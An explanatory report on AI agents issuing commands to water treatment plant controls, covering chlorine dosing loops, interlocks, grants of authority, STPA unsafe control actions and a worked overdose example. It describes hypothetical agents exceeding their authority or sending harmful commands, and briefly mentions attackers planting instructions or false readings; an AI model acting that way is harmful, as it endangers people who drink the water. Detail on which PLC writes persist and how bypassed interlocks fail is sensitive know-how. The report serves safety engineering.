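# AI agents in industrial control systems: unsafe process changes and the cost of stopping, with water treatment as the main case

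## How is a water treatment plant controlled, and where could an AI agent act?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and drive physical equipment. According to *Drinking Water 2024*, the annual report of England's Drinking Water Inspectorate, OT in a waterworks runs the pumps that move water forward, the chemical dosing pumps, the valves, and the systems that shut a plant down to protect water quality. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools. If one of those tools can write to OT, the agent can speed up a pump, close a valve or drain a tank. Refineries, power stations and chemical works face the same problem. Water treatment is a useful main case because the process is fairly easy to follow, and because a plant can hurt people by undertreating water, overtreating it or delivering none.

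### From the river to the tap

Surface water carries more sediment, germs and chemicals than groundwater, so a plant on a river or lake needs more stages, according to the CDC's *How Water Treatment Works*. The first stage is the intake, where bar screens must be strong enough to keep out wood, fish and even shopping carts, which would damage the machinery behind them, according to an EBSCO reference article. The water must also be clean enough for the plant to treat. *Functional Safety Concept to Support Hazard Assessment and Risk Management* (Tchórzewska-Cieślak, Pietrucha-Urbanik and Eid, 2021) describes upstream monitoring stations that send readings such as turbidity (cloudiness) and pH to the plant, so that operators can change the treatment or close the intake before bad water arrives.

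Next the plant adds a coagulant, usually a salt of aluminum or iron, which binds fine dirt together. Gentle mixing forms larger clumps called flocs, which sink in a settling basin. The dose has to suit the raw water, which changes after every storm, and dosing must not stop. Idaho's rules, as published by Justia, require coagulation and flocculation at all times while a conventional filtration plant is running. The clearer water at the top of the basin then passes through filters of sand, gravel or charcoal, which remove parasites, bacteria and viruses. The filters depend on the earlier stages, so the federal definitions in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, treat coagulation, flocculation, sedimentation and filtration as one series.

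Disinfection, usually with some form of chlorine, kills germs that get through the filters. The chlorine also leaves a residual, a small amount of disinfectant that keeps killing germs in the pipes. According to the CDC, ultraviolet light and ozone work well inside the plant but leave no residual. eCFR's *§ 141.72 Disinfection* requires a filtered system to remove or inactivate at least 99.9 percent of *Giardia* cysts (a gut parasite) and 99.99 percent of viruses. These percentages apply to all the treatment stages combined, so if a filter performs badly, the chlorine has to kill more germs.

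How well chlorine disinfects water depends on its concentration and how long it stays in the water. Engineers multiply the two and call the product CT. Suppose a storage tank holds water for 60 minutes at 1.0 mg of chlorine per liter, which gives a CT of 60. If the flow through the tank doubles, the water spends only 30 minutes there and the CT falls to 30, even if the chlorine reading stays the same. Storage therefore has to provide contact time as well as a reserve for peak demand and firefighting. The pumps after the tank must keep the pressure high enough to supply every tap and hydrant but low enough not to break pipes.

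### One chlorine loop, from sensor to shutdown

A hypothetical plant that treats 400 cubic meters of water an hour and adds 2 mg of chlorine to each liter needs 800 grams of chlorine an hour. If the chlorine comes as a solution of 125 grams per liter, the dosing pump has to deliver 6.4 liters an hour.

In this loop, a flow meter measures the water coming in, and an analyzer further downstream measures the residual. Both send readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps and valves. The PLC first adjusts the pump's rate in proportion to the flow. Without that step, a fall in flow from 400 to 200 cubic meters an hour would double the dose from 2 to 4 mg per liter. The New Jersey Administrative Code requires the feed rate to be paced by flow or by residual and to stay within five percent of the intended rate.

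Dirtier water uses up more chlorine, so the PLC cannot set the right dose from flow alone. It also compares the measured residual with a setpoint, or target value, of say 1.0 mg per liter, and turns the pump up or down to correct the difference. Design guidance from the State of Connecticut recommends this combination of flow pacing and feedback. Engineers call ordinary automatic loops like this one regulatory control, and it can run for weeks without anyone touching it. The setpoint has to sit between two legal limits. Under the federal disinfection rule, the residual in water entering the pipes cannot stay below 0.2 mg per liter for more than four hours, and J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024), a reprint of the upper limits, gives 4.0 mg per liter for chlorine.

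When the residual drifts out of its band, an alarm sounds. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires plants that run unattended to have alarms for a failed chemical feeder and for a feed above or below its range, along with designated standby operators and a manual override for every function. The alarm appears on the operator's screen, part of the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, where the operator can change the setpoint, switch the pump to manual or stop it. Panguluri, Nelson and Wyman describe SCADA as standard in medium to large drinking water utilities and present in many small ones.

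A treatment plant can keep running without its SCADA computer. CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, reports that ransomware hit the SCADA computer of a wastewater plant in Maine in July 2021. Staff ran treatment by hand, using local controls and more frequent rounds, until they had restored the computer. Minnesota's design rules require that automatically controlled chlorine feeders be able to revert to manual control (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2014).

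An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an equipment action when a stated condition holds, so unlike an alarm, it doesn't need anyone to respond. Connecticut's guidance describes the simplest kind, a flow switch wired in series with the dosing pump, so that the pump loses power when the water stops moving. New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules' *Safety Criteria for Chemical Additive(s) Proposal* requires at least two protections against overfeed wherever a plant doses a chemical continuously. For example, a plant may tie the dosing pump's circuit to the main water pump's circuit and add an analyzer that can disconnect the dosing pump. WaterISAC's *12 Cybersecurity Fundamentals for Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2024), from the US water sector's security information center, describes an interlock for sodium hydroxide, which plants add to raise pH. If the pH goes far too high,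 a contact on the pH analyzer shuts off the dosing pump through a relay that no command from the PLC or the screen can override. But the relay depends on the analyzer, and if the control loop uses the same probe, a probe that reads low can make the loop add too much sodium hydroxide and also keep the relay from shutting off the pump.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) comes last. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Tchórzewska-Cieślak and colleagues define it as a system independent of the automation that controls the process. They say that in a waterworks it would cut off the raw water and safely power down valves, motors and pumps, and that it should act only when a hazard is certain or highly probable. They add that contamination spreads slowly through a water network compared with a runaway in a nuclear reactor,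 so earlier warnings have a good chance of making the SIS unnecessary. A pressure surge from a badly timed pump start, however, gives far less warning than contamination does.

If a plant's protective systems have their own sensors, a bad control sensor can disrupt the controls without disabling the protection. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests an AI agent on a simulated chemical process, models this separation. Its eleven protective interlocks read the plant's true physical state, while the ordinary controls get measurements that may be noisy or wrong. Water plants can be built differently. *Toward `verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017) describes the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore, a scaled-down but working plant with 25 sensors and 26 actuators, which has its safety mechanisms in the PLCs themselves. WaterISAC warns about this arrangement because anyone who compromises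 a PLC that holds both the control logic and the safety logic can manipulate the process and bypass the protection from one device.

It is hard to establish how many small waterworks lack a separate SIS. CISA's 2021 advisory, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, urges utilities to install independent physical protections and identifies smaller systems as the ones that would benefit. This suggests that some small systems lack such protections, but the advisory doesn't measure how many. The protections it lists are modest: a chemical pump or tank too small to cause a serious overdose, gearing that keeps a valve from moving too fast, and pressure switches. A small plant may well rely on these and a few wired interlocks, so nobody should connect an agent to one on the assumption that it has an SIS.

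The mildest way an agent could intervene in this loop is to change the setpoint, and the PLC would then control to the new value as usual. An agent with an operator's rights could also take the pump out of automatic and fix its speed, or silence an alarm. One with an engineer's rights could rewrite the PLC's logic, including any interlock that exists only in that code, but it could not rewire the flow switch or install a larger pump.

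### Which AI sits at which level

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort plant equipment and networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Joint guidance published in 2025 by the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners gives examples of AI uses for each level.

| Purdue level | What sits there in a waterworks | AI uses given by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
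|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Chlorine analyzer, flow meter, dosing pump, valves | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA and operator screens | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
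| 3, site-wide supervision | Archive of plant data, maintenance planning | Models that predict maintenance needs or give operators recommendations |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office systems | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; analysis of plant data and detection of threats |

The guidance describes machine learning as typical of levels 0 to 3 and language models as typical of levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant. An agent that sends commands to a dosing pump does not fit this division. Its model may run on an office server or in a distant data center, while its commands change a setpoint at level 2 or PLC code at level 1. For safety, the level where a command takes effect matters more than the level where the model runs.

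"AI" can refer to very different kinds of control system here. The same guidance uses the term broadly enough to include ladder logic, the rule-based code that PLCs have run for decades, though its advice concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents. In the chlorine loop, older automatic control uses a formula to calculate pump speed from flow and chlorine residual. An engineer can read the formula and work out the pump speed for any pair of readings. A learned controller replaces the formula with a function fitted to data or found by trial and error in a simulator. This function is harder to interpret, but it still takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a pump speed, so limits on that one output are easy to write.

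A language-model agent is less restricted in what it can read and do. It can read shift notes, manuals and alarm text as well as measurements, and it can choose among whatever tools it has, so its next command might concern chlorine, a filter or the intake. The guidance notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. A plant can also combine all three types of control, with an agent choosing setpoints for a learned controller and conventional interlocks operating beneath both.

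### Three grants of authority

What an agent can do to a plant also depends on what the owner lets it do. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the actions that language models recommend in industrial plants, distinguishes three kinds of authority an owner can grant. Its two worked examples are a chemical reactor and a distillation column, but the distinction applies easily to water treatment.

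- **Advisory.** The agent may explain, recommend checks and suggest that a person be called in. It might report that the river has turned colder, that chlorine works more slowly in cold water, and that the operator should consider a higher setpoint. It cannot issue the change as an instruction that the plant would execute.
- **Supervised.** The agent may propose a bounded correction, such as raising the setpoint from 1.0 to 1.2 mg per liter, once the conditions in the procedure are met. A person approves the command before it takes effect.
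- **Constrained autonomous.** The agent acts without asking, but only with a predefined set of actions and inside fixed limits. It might move the setpoint anywhere between 0.8 and 1.5 mg per liter, by at most 0.1 an hour.

Misra and colleagues add the rule that bad sensor data, abnormal conditions or site policy may narrow an agent's authority partway through an incident, but the agent cannot widen it by claiming that the situation demands more. A fix that exceeds the agent's role fails the test even if it is technically sound. In one of their distillation-column cases, the agent lacks the authority to act directly and has to escalate.

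### The two failures

An agent with any of these grants can contribute to two kinds of harm. The first is an unsafe process state. The process state is the plant's current physical condition: its levels, flows, pressures, temperatures, concentrations and equipment positions. It is unsafe when it endangers the people who drink the water, the staff or the equipment. Suppose an agent told to save chemicals lowers the chlorine setpoint from 1.0 to 0.1 mg per liter. The plant then sends out water with half the legal minimum of disinfectant, even though every device is working. The PLC holds the residual at 0.1, and an alarm that triggers only when the residual departs from the setpoint does not go off.

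The other is a loss of availability, the share of time the plant delivers its service. During a wave of cyberattacks on Minnesota utilities in 2026, an attack on Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, knocked out the computerized controls and shut down the well and the treatment plant. Roxey's *Read the Gauge, Not the Screen* recounts that public works crews had the plant running again in about two hours and that nobody in the state received a notice to boil water. The attack interrupted service but did not affect water quality. An agent could cause the same outage without any attacker, for instance by shutting off the well pump because it had flagged a sensor as unreliable.

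Federal law already accounts for cases where shutting off poorly disinfected water could also be dangerous. A surface-water system that does not filter must have either backup disinfection equipment with its own power supply or an automatic shut-off that stops delivery whenever the disinfectant residual falls below 0.2 mg per liter. If the state finds that the shut-off would cause an unreasonable risk to health or interfere with firefighting, the system must install the backup equipment instead.

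## How can an agent's command make a process unsafe?

Water plants open valves, start pumps and change setpoints every day, so nobody can tell from a command's wording alone whether it is dangerous. Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify when an ordinary command becomes dangerous. They start from the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and work out how each command could contribute to a loss. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. They point out that engineers would never have built a command into the system if it were always unsafe. Their definition of a hazard is broad enough to include a loss of service, so the method covers a needless shutdown as well as a poisoned supply.

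### Four ways a command can be unsafe

A controller can fail to give a needed command, give a harmful one, give a correct one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas describe this list as provably complete, though each kind has variants.

An agent that does nothing when in doubt can still cause harm. After a storm, for example, river water carries more dirt, and the plant needs more coagulant to remove it. If the agent leaves the coagulant dose at the dry-weather value, particles start to pass through the filters. North Carolina DEQ's *Appendix B to Subpart Q*, which gives standard wording for public notices about contaminants, states that cloudiness has no health effects of its own but can interfere with disinfection and help microbes grow.

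A command can be harmful in three ways. It can be wrong in any amount, such as opening a storage tank's drain valve while firefighters are drawing on the tank. It can be the wrong size, such as a chlorine dose of 20 mg per liter when the water needs 2. This error is easy to miss because the agent has chosen the right pump and the right kind of command. A command can also move the process in the wrong direction, such as adding sodium hydroxide to water whose pH is already too high.

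When a plant restarts after an outage, water should be moving before the dosing pump starts. If an agent starts the dosing pump first, chlorine solution collects in the still pipe and then moves downstream as a concentrated slug. A flow switch wired to the dosing pump would prevent this, but STPA analysts still list the command as unsafe. Leveson and Thomas argue that a safeguard may fail or prove too weak, and that nobody would deliberately design a controller to rely on it.

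A command can be unsafe because of its duration. An agent filling a storage tank overnight may stop the pump too soon and leave too little water for the morning peak, or run it too long and overflow the tank. Leveson and Thomas apply this category only to commands that stay in force over time. If the pump takes separate start and stop commands, an overflow counts as a late stop command, so the analyst finds the problem either way.

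Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that errors of timing and duration may be the hardest to prevent, because AI systems and the people who control them can work at very different speeds. Their paper is about people controlling AI systems in general. In a waterworks, the agent can also be faster than the process it controls, sending a dozen commands before a large tank shows the effect of the first.

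### What leads an agent to send an unsafe command

Leveson and Thomas distinguish an unsafe command from its cause. If an agent lowers the chlorine dose while the residual is 0.3 mg per liter, the command is unsafe, and the cause might be an analyzer that showed 1.0 mg per liter. The distinction is useful with language models because an agent's written explanation may be consistent with the incorrect reading, in which case a reviewer who sees only the explanation and the reading will find nothing wrong.

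A faulty sensor can lead an agent to add too much chlorine. Suppose the tube that feeds the chlorine analyzer clogs, and the reading drops from 1.0 to 0.1 mg per liter while the real residual is still 1.0. The PLC's feedback control speeds up the dosing pump. An agent that accepts the reading may also raise the setpoint or the pump's upper limit. The agent could instead check the reading against the pump's output. At its usual rate, the pump adds 2 mg of chlorine to each liter, so a residual near zero means either that the demand for chlorine has suddenly risen by a large amount or that the measurement is wrong. A technician could find out which by testing the water with a hand-held kit.

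Missing data can mislead an agent in the same way. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that assume a default value when no reading arrives. If the plant network fails and the agent's data tool keeps returning the last stored number, the residual appears steady even though no new readings are arriving.

An agent's command can be unsafe because it uses the wrong units or goes to the wrong equipment. Many PLCs store decimal values as whole numbers. If a register holds tenths of a milligram per liter, 20 means a dose of 2 mg/L. An agent that assumes the register holds hundredths will write 200 to get 2 mg/L, and the plant will dose 20 mg/L. A format check would not catch the mistake because 200 is an ordinary register value.

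*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists known weaknesses of language models: they invent component names, choose wrong routes through a plant's operating states, and select actuators that do not match the chosen state. Its examples come from a mixing module and a chemical reactor, not from water treatment, and it gives no error rates. An invented name may do little direct harm, because the plant has no such device to move, but a real name that belongs to the wrong pump is worse. If an agent speeds up the sodium hydroxide pump instead of the chlorine pump, the water's pH rises and its chlorine dose stays too low.

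An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still take the wrong action. Misra and colleagues describe a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but may still recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow measurement, or comes after the process has crossed a safety limit. Something similar could happen at a water treatment plant with four filters. An agent correctly finds that one filter is letting particles through and takes it out of service. The plant's total flow has not changed, so each remaining filter has to handle a third more water and may start to let particles through as well. The agent should have reduced the flow first.

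Misra and colleagues also recognize the opposite case, in which a model does not find the exact fault but responds acceptably by holding, checking or calling a person. A high diagnosis score is therefore weak evidence that an agent's actions are safe. Their white paper gives no figures for how often models diagnose a fault correctly but then choose a bad action.

A command that is safe when a dosing pump is in automatic can be unsafe when the pump is in manual, and only one status bit distinguishes the two modes. When an agent halves the flow through a plant, the PLC usually slows the chlorine pump to match, so the dose stays about the same. But if a technician has put the pump in manual while cleaning the analyzer, the pump keeps running at the same speed and the dose doubles.

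Recovery from a fault makes this harder because it often requires a change of mode followed by new setpoints. Vyas and colleagues warn that an agent can lose track of which stage it is in and mistake feedback about one stage for a failure of the other. A plant that switches from a river to a well needs different chemical doses afterward. If an agent adjusts the doses before the well water arrives, it will treat river water with doses meant for well water.

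Because control loops interact, an agent can also improve one reading while making the water less safe. When chlorine dissolves, part of it becomes hypochlorous acid, which kills germs well, and part becomes hypochlorite ion, which is less effective. The split depends strongly on pH. Health Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* give the acid's share at 0°C as about 95.5 percent at pH 6.5 and 17.5 percent at pH 8.5. Suppose an agent raises the pH from 6.5 to 8.5 to protect pipes from corrosion. An analyzer that measures both forms together still shows 1.0 mg per liter, so the chlorine loop doesn't change the dose, even though the water now contains less than a fifth as much hypochlorous acid. Neither loop would trigger an alarm, because both are at their setpoints.

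A model of the plant can be accurate when engineers install it and wrong a year later. Leveson and Thomas say that commands can become unsafe when control rules no longer suit a system that has changed or degraded. Health Canada notes that sodium hypochlorite solution, which supplies chlorine, deteriorates unless operators protect it from heat and light. If the solution weakens from 125 to 100 grams per liter, a pump running at 6.4 liters an hour adds 1.6 mg of chlorine to each liter of water instead of 2 mg. Feedback from the chlorine residual would correct this, but an agent that calculates pump speed from the label on the drum would underdose every day. A model can also become inaccurate as filters age, probes get dirty and river water changes with the seasons.

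Vyas and colleagues note that providers may also change a cloud-hosted AI model without notice. They expect such an update to break the format of an agent's output more often than its reasoning, and broken formats are easier to detect automatically. Still, an agent that has handled storms well for a year could respond differently to the next one if its model was updated without the plant's knowledge.

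An attacker who feeds an agent false readings or planted instructions can deliberately bring about many of these errors.

### Why a PLC can accept a command that changes nothing

Many times a second, a PLC reads the sensors, runs its program and sends the results to the equipment. Suppose the program calculates the dosing pump's speed from the flow and the residual each time it runs. An agent writes a speed of 90 percent to the place in memory where the program keeps its result. The write is valid, so the PLC acknowledges it. A fraction of a second later, the program calculates 45 percent again and overwrites the agent's number, so the pump's speed hardly changes, if at all. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn PLC access into physical effects, scores an acknowledged write separately from a physical change.

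To have a lasting effect, the agent has to write to a value that the program uses but does not calculate, such as the setpoint, or switch the pump to manual. Even then, the process may not respond. An interlock may be holding the pump off, a valve may have jammed, or the chlorine tank may be empty while the pump runs normally. The plant may also lack the capacity. Vyas and colleagues describe a reactor temperature that the cooling system, already at its limit, cannot reach. Similarly, raising the chlorine setpoint to 3 mg per liter has no effect if the dosing pump is already at full speed.

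STPA separately considers how a correct command can still lead to a hazardous state. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) restates the two ways this can happen: the equipment may carry out the command badly, or the process may not respond as expected.

The ordinary control loop can protect a plant by overwriting a bad value within moments. It can also overwrite a needed correction without the agent noticing. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller acts as if its earlier commands had worked. In their aircraft example, an automatic brake fails to send a command because it wrongly registers the plane as already braking. A water treatment agent could likewise record that it had raised a low chlorine dose and move on while the dose stayed low.

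A write that has no immediate effect can also cause trouble later. If an agent sets a pump's manual speed while the loop is in automatic, some controllers store the value, and the pump runs at that speed when an operator switches it to manual, possibly days later. An agent should therefore confirm a command by its physical result, such as the pump's measured output or the residual downstream, because an acknowledgment shows only that the PLC received the value.

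### A tenfold chlorine dose, worked through

A hypothetical storage tank holds 2,000 cubic meters, and 10,000 cubic meters of water pass through it each day. Dividing the volume by the flow gives the tank's time constant of 0.2 days, or 4.8 hours, which determines how fast its contents respond to a change in the incoming water. The tank and the water entering it both start at 2 mg of chlorine per liter. Then an agent raises the incoming dose to 20 mg per liter, perhaps through the units error described above. The dosing pump is in manual, so the PLC does not correct the dose.

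The chlorine in the tank rises at a rate equal to the difference between the incoming and existing concentrations, divided by the time constant. At first that is 18 divided by 4.8, or 3.75 mg per liter each hour. The rise slows as the tank catches up with the incoming water. With t in hours, the concentration is:

C(t) = 20 − 18 exp(−t/4.8)

Setting C(t) to 4 mg per liter, the US upper limit for chlorine, makes the exponential equal 16/18, so t = 4.8 × ln(18/16), or about 0.57 hours. The tank therefore passes the limit after about 34 minutes. The plant's recovery margin includes the time left for a correction to succeed.

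If someone notices after an hour, the tank has reached about 5.4 mg per liter. Once the dose is back at 2, incoming water with less chlorine has to dilute what is already in the tank, and the concentration takes another 2.5 hours to fall to 4. A one-hour mistake therefore keeps the tank above 4 for about three hours. Stopping the dose brings the level down faster, as the last column shows.

| Length of overdose | Peak in tank (mg per liter) | Time to return to 4 with the dose back at 2 | Time to return to 4 with dosing stopped |
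|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3.8 | Never passes 4 | Never passes 4 |
| 1 hour | 5.4 | 2.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 2 hours | 8.1 | 5.4 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 4 hours | 12.2 | 7.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 8 hours | 16.6 | 9.5 hours | 6.8 hours |

Stopping the dosing pump is only a temporary remedy, because somebody has to start dosing again. If an agent stops the pump while the tank is at its normal 2 mg per liter and nobody restarts it, the concentration follows 2 exp(−t/4.8), with t in hours, and reaches 0.2 mg per liter, the legal minimum for water entering the pipes, after about 11 hours. Disinfection weakens well before that, because the concentration halves in 3.3 hours. CT, the product of concentration and contact time, also halves if the flow is unchanged.

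These figures depend on two simplifications. The first is that incoming water mixes instantly throughout the tank. In a long tank with baffles, water leaves in something closer to the order it entered. In the extreme case, where no mixing occurs, an analyzer at the outlet would show no change for 4.8 hours, and then its reading would jump to 20 mg per liter. An agent monitoring only that outlet would detect its mistake too late to keep the water out of the pipes, unless the plant could shut the outlet or divert the flow.

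The second simplification is that chlorine doesn't decay. In real water, ammonia, iron and manganese use it up quickly and natural organic matter more slowly, according to Health Canada. Decay would delay the rise past 4 and speed up the fall after dosing stopped. If reactions removed chlorine at a steady rate of 10 percent an hour, the tank's chlorine level would drop from 2 to 0.2 in about 7.5 hours instead of 11.

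The dosing pump's capacity limits the dose an agent can cause. With a solution of 125 grams per liter, this plant needs about 6.7 liters an hour for a dose of 2 mg per liter and 67 liters an hour for a dose of 20 mg per liter. A pump with a maximum of 15 liters an hour would limit the dose to 4.5 mg per liter. The concentration in the tank would then take nearly eight hours to pass 4 mg per liter, however high a number the agent wrote.

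An agent can reach a similar overdose without any single large command. Suppose it raises the dose from 2 to 3 mg per liter to bring the tank to 3. After five minutes the tank has risen by less than 0.02, which an analyzer might not detect. The agent concludes the change was too small, adds another 1 mg per liter, and keeps doing so every five minutes. When the tank reads 3, after 55 minutes, the incoming dose is 13. If the agent now holds that dose because the reading looks right, the tank passes 4 within another half hour. A limit on the size of each step would have allowed all of these commands. The agent also needed to wait long enough between steps for the tank to respond.

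### What too much and too little chlorine do to people

The upper limit of 4 mg per liter is a long-term limit. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2009), a summary table from the US environmental regulator, lists chlorine's health effects under long-term exposure. Under the current rule in the eCFR, compliance is based on a running annual average, which the utility calculates every quarter from monthly averages of its samples. The one-hour overdose above would raise a full year's average by only about 0.002 mg per liter, even if the samples captured all of it. A plant that normally ran at 2 mg per liter could dose at 20 mg per liter for about 40 days before its annual average passed 4 mg per liter. The rule defines acute violations, based on daily samples, for chlorine dioxide, a different disinfectant, but not for chlorine.

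An agent that checks its commands only against the legal average could therefore approve a severe but short overdose. In the example, 4 mg per liter is still a reasonable alarm level, though it is not the threshold for poisoning. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a slightly higher guideline value of 5 mg per liter. According to the standard US notice, as North Carolina DEQ reproduces it, water well above the limit could irritate some people's eyes and nose and upset some people's stomachs.

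A chlorine overdose can also deprive people of drinking water even if it injures nobody, because they may refuse to drink overchlorinated water. Health Canada cites a US survey in which the average person could taste free chlorine at 0.82 mg per liter, although 46 percent could not detect it at about 1 mg per liter. It also reports a WHO warning that people who dislike the taste could reject a safe source.

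Too little chlorine can let germs reach the tap. The federal minimum of 0.2 mg per liter applies over a much shorter period than the upper limit. In the example where dosing stops, the plant would break the rule about 15 hours later, including the four hours the eCFR allows below the minimum. The standard notice for inadequately treated water warns of bacteria, viruses and parasites that can cause nausea, cramps, diarrhea and headaches. If tests find *E. coli* or other fecal bacteria, the notice also warns that infants, young children, some elderly people and people with severely weakened immune systems may face a special risk.

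The harm from losing the chlorine residual depends on what is in the water and on the other treatment stages. According to Health Canada, a normal residual in the pipes readily kills bacteria such as *E. coli* O157:H7 but has little effect on *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium*, two parasites that resist chlorine. Losing the residual therefore matters most when bacteria enter through a leak or survive treatment. If an agent lets the filters perform badly, parasites can get through even when the residual is normal.

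## How do these failures differ from data failures?

In their guidance on AI in plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC define security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. They use "safety" only for physical harm to people or property. A data failure breaches security in that sense, as when a stranger reads a customer database, an error corrupts it, or nobody can open it. A process failure is an unsafe process state or a loss of service.

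Availability refers to the information system in data security and to the physical service in industrial control. The Maine wastewater plant lost its SCADA computer but kept treating water by hand, so only the information system was unavailable. An agent that shuts off a well pump causes the opposite failure, in which the town runs out of water while every screen still works.

### A theft and a wrong command in the same factory

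Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) staged both kinds of failure on a laboratory assembly line with a conveyor and a robot for *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The intruder is a person with stolen login details rather than an AI agent, and the line is not a waterworks, but the two incidents are easy to compare because they involve the same line and the same stolen account.

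In the theft, the intruder copied a large amount of data from the plant's archive of readings. Security staff saw the unusual traffic on a dashboard and called the operator, who reported no effect on production. The team rated the incident low severity. They disconnected the database and used a copy in the cloud while the line kept running, then rebuilt the local database from a backup.

In the other incident, the intruder changed one setting on the conveyor's PLC, so the line expected parts for a different product from the one the operator had loaded. The value was valid, and the intruder did not touch the PLC's program. During an unstaffed shift, the line rejected the parts and dropped them on the floor. The operator found the pile, reset the line and reported a mistake. The same thing happened the next day, and management wrongly disciplined the operator. An engineer didn't ask the security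 staff to check their alerts until the fourth day, and they found nothing obviously suspicious. The team detected the intruder a day later, after adding an alarm for any unauthorized connection to that PLC.

An AI agent with the same access could send that command by mistake, and it would look just as ordinary in the logs.

| | Leaked or corrupted database | Wrong process state |
|---|---|---|
| What suffers | Privacy, money, trade secrets, and work that relies on the records | People who drink the water, staff, equipment, and the service itself |
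| How fast | Copying may take minutes, but the harm depends on what someone later does with the data | The process sets the pace, from seconds for a pressure surge to hours for a large tank |
| Whether a backup helps | It can repair corrupted data but cannot undo a leak | It can restore programs and settings but not the water, heat or pressure |
| Who can notice | Mainly security staff, from logs and network traffic | Mainly operators, from readings and equipment, or customers at the tap |
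| Whether stopping the software ends the harm | It ends further copying or corruption | Often it does not, because the PLC keeps the last setpoint and material already in the process keeps moving |

Staff can restore a chlorine setpoint from a PLC backup in minutes, but an overdosed tank still needs hours of dilution. The backup may also be wrong for current conditions. If staff saved the settings in a dry week and restore them after a storm, the coagulant dose will be too low for the dirtier river water.

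Security logs record who connected and what they sent, while plant readings record what happened to the process. Powell and colleagues' fictional team solved the conveyor case only by comparing recordings of the intruder's sessions with the archive of settings. There may be less time for this kind of investigation when an agent is involved. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

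### Why plants rank confidentiality lower

NIST's 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* says that OT usually puts human safety first and protection of the process second, while ordinary information systems put confidentiality and integrity first. It adds that even a moment of downtime may be unacceptable in OT but is not a major risk in ordinary information systems. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, so the details may change.

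The order reflects which failures do the most harm in each kind of system. A payroll office can catch up after an hour offline, but it cannot make published salaries secret again. At a waterworks, it usually does little harm if a stranger reads the turbidity figures, but an interruption is serious because the town needs water all day.

Safety engineers and security specialists also tolerate risk differently. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) describes safety engineers as conservative because they are trying to prevent deaths and injuries. Security specialists more often weigh a risk against the benefits of accepting it, and the security standards examined in the paper set no universal level of acceptable risk.

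NIST recommends strict control of access to operational technology, without hampering an operator in an emergency. An office system can reasonably lock an account for 15 minutes after several wrong passwords. In the chlorine example, the tank passed 4 mg per liter after 34 minutes, so the same lockout would use up nearly half the time available. A plant can restrict an agent's account much more tightly than the controls an operator needs to overrule the agent.

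Office computers often install security updates automatically. In a plant, NIST says, both the vendor and the owner need to test an update thoroughly, and the owner may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to install it. Plant equipment typically lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and some of it runs operating systems that no longer receive patches.

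Johnson and colleagues describe a related conflict over evidence. Engineers expect a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, to remain valid until the system or its use changes substantially. Security arguments need revising much more often, as people discover new weaknesses. An agent whose model changes every few months makes this conflict worse, because each new model may behave differently from the one the engineers assessed.

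**Incident response.** Security staff who find an intruder on an office network can usually disconnect machines, reboot them and restore backups. NIST warns that rebooting may be unacceptable in a plant. Powell and colleagues add that an intrusion prevention system, which blocks suspicious traffic automatically, could accidentally stop a safety function. In another of their scenarios, "shut down" means the conveyor stops safely while all the computers stay on, and a safety officer reviews the team's later isolation steps in advance.

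*Principles of operational technology cyber security*, from ASD's ACSC, asks whether a utility would send staff to a site whose safety depends on software an intruder may have altered. It also asks whether the utility can trust backups made while the intruder was present, and whether anyone can confirm the plant is safe after restoring them. Security staff cannot answer these questions alone, so the document calls for a process engineer to take part in planning and recovery.

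Putting safety and availability first has drawbacks. A plant that delays software updates to avoid outages gives attackers more time to exploit known flaws, and NIST counts unpatched software among a system's greatest vulnerabilities. Spare equipment helps a plant keep running, but Johnson and colleagues point out that redundancy also gives an attacker more options. A plant must also sometimes choose between safety and continued service.

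### When a correct alarm comes too late

Recovery margin is the physical room and time left for a corrective action to succeed. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, illustrate it with a tank in a simulated water treatment plant. The tank's level is normally 80, an alarm sounds at 90, and the tank overflows above 100.

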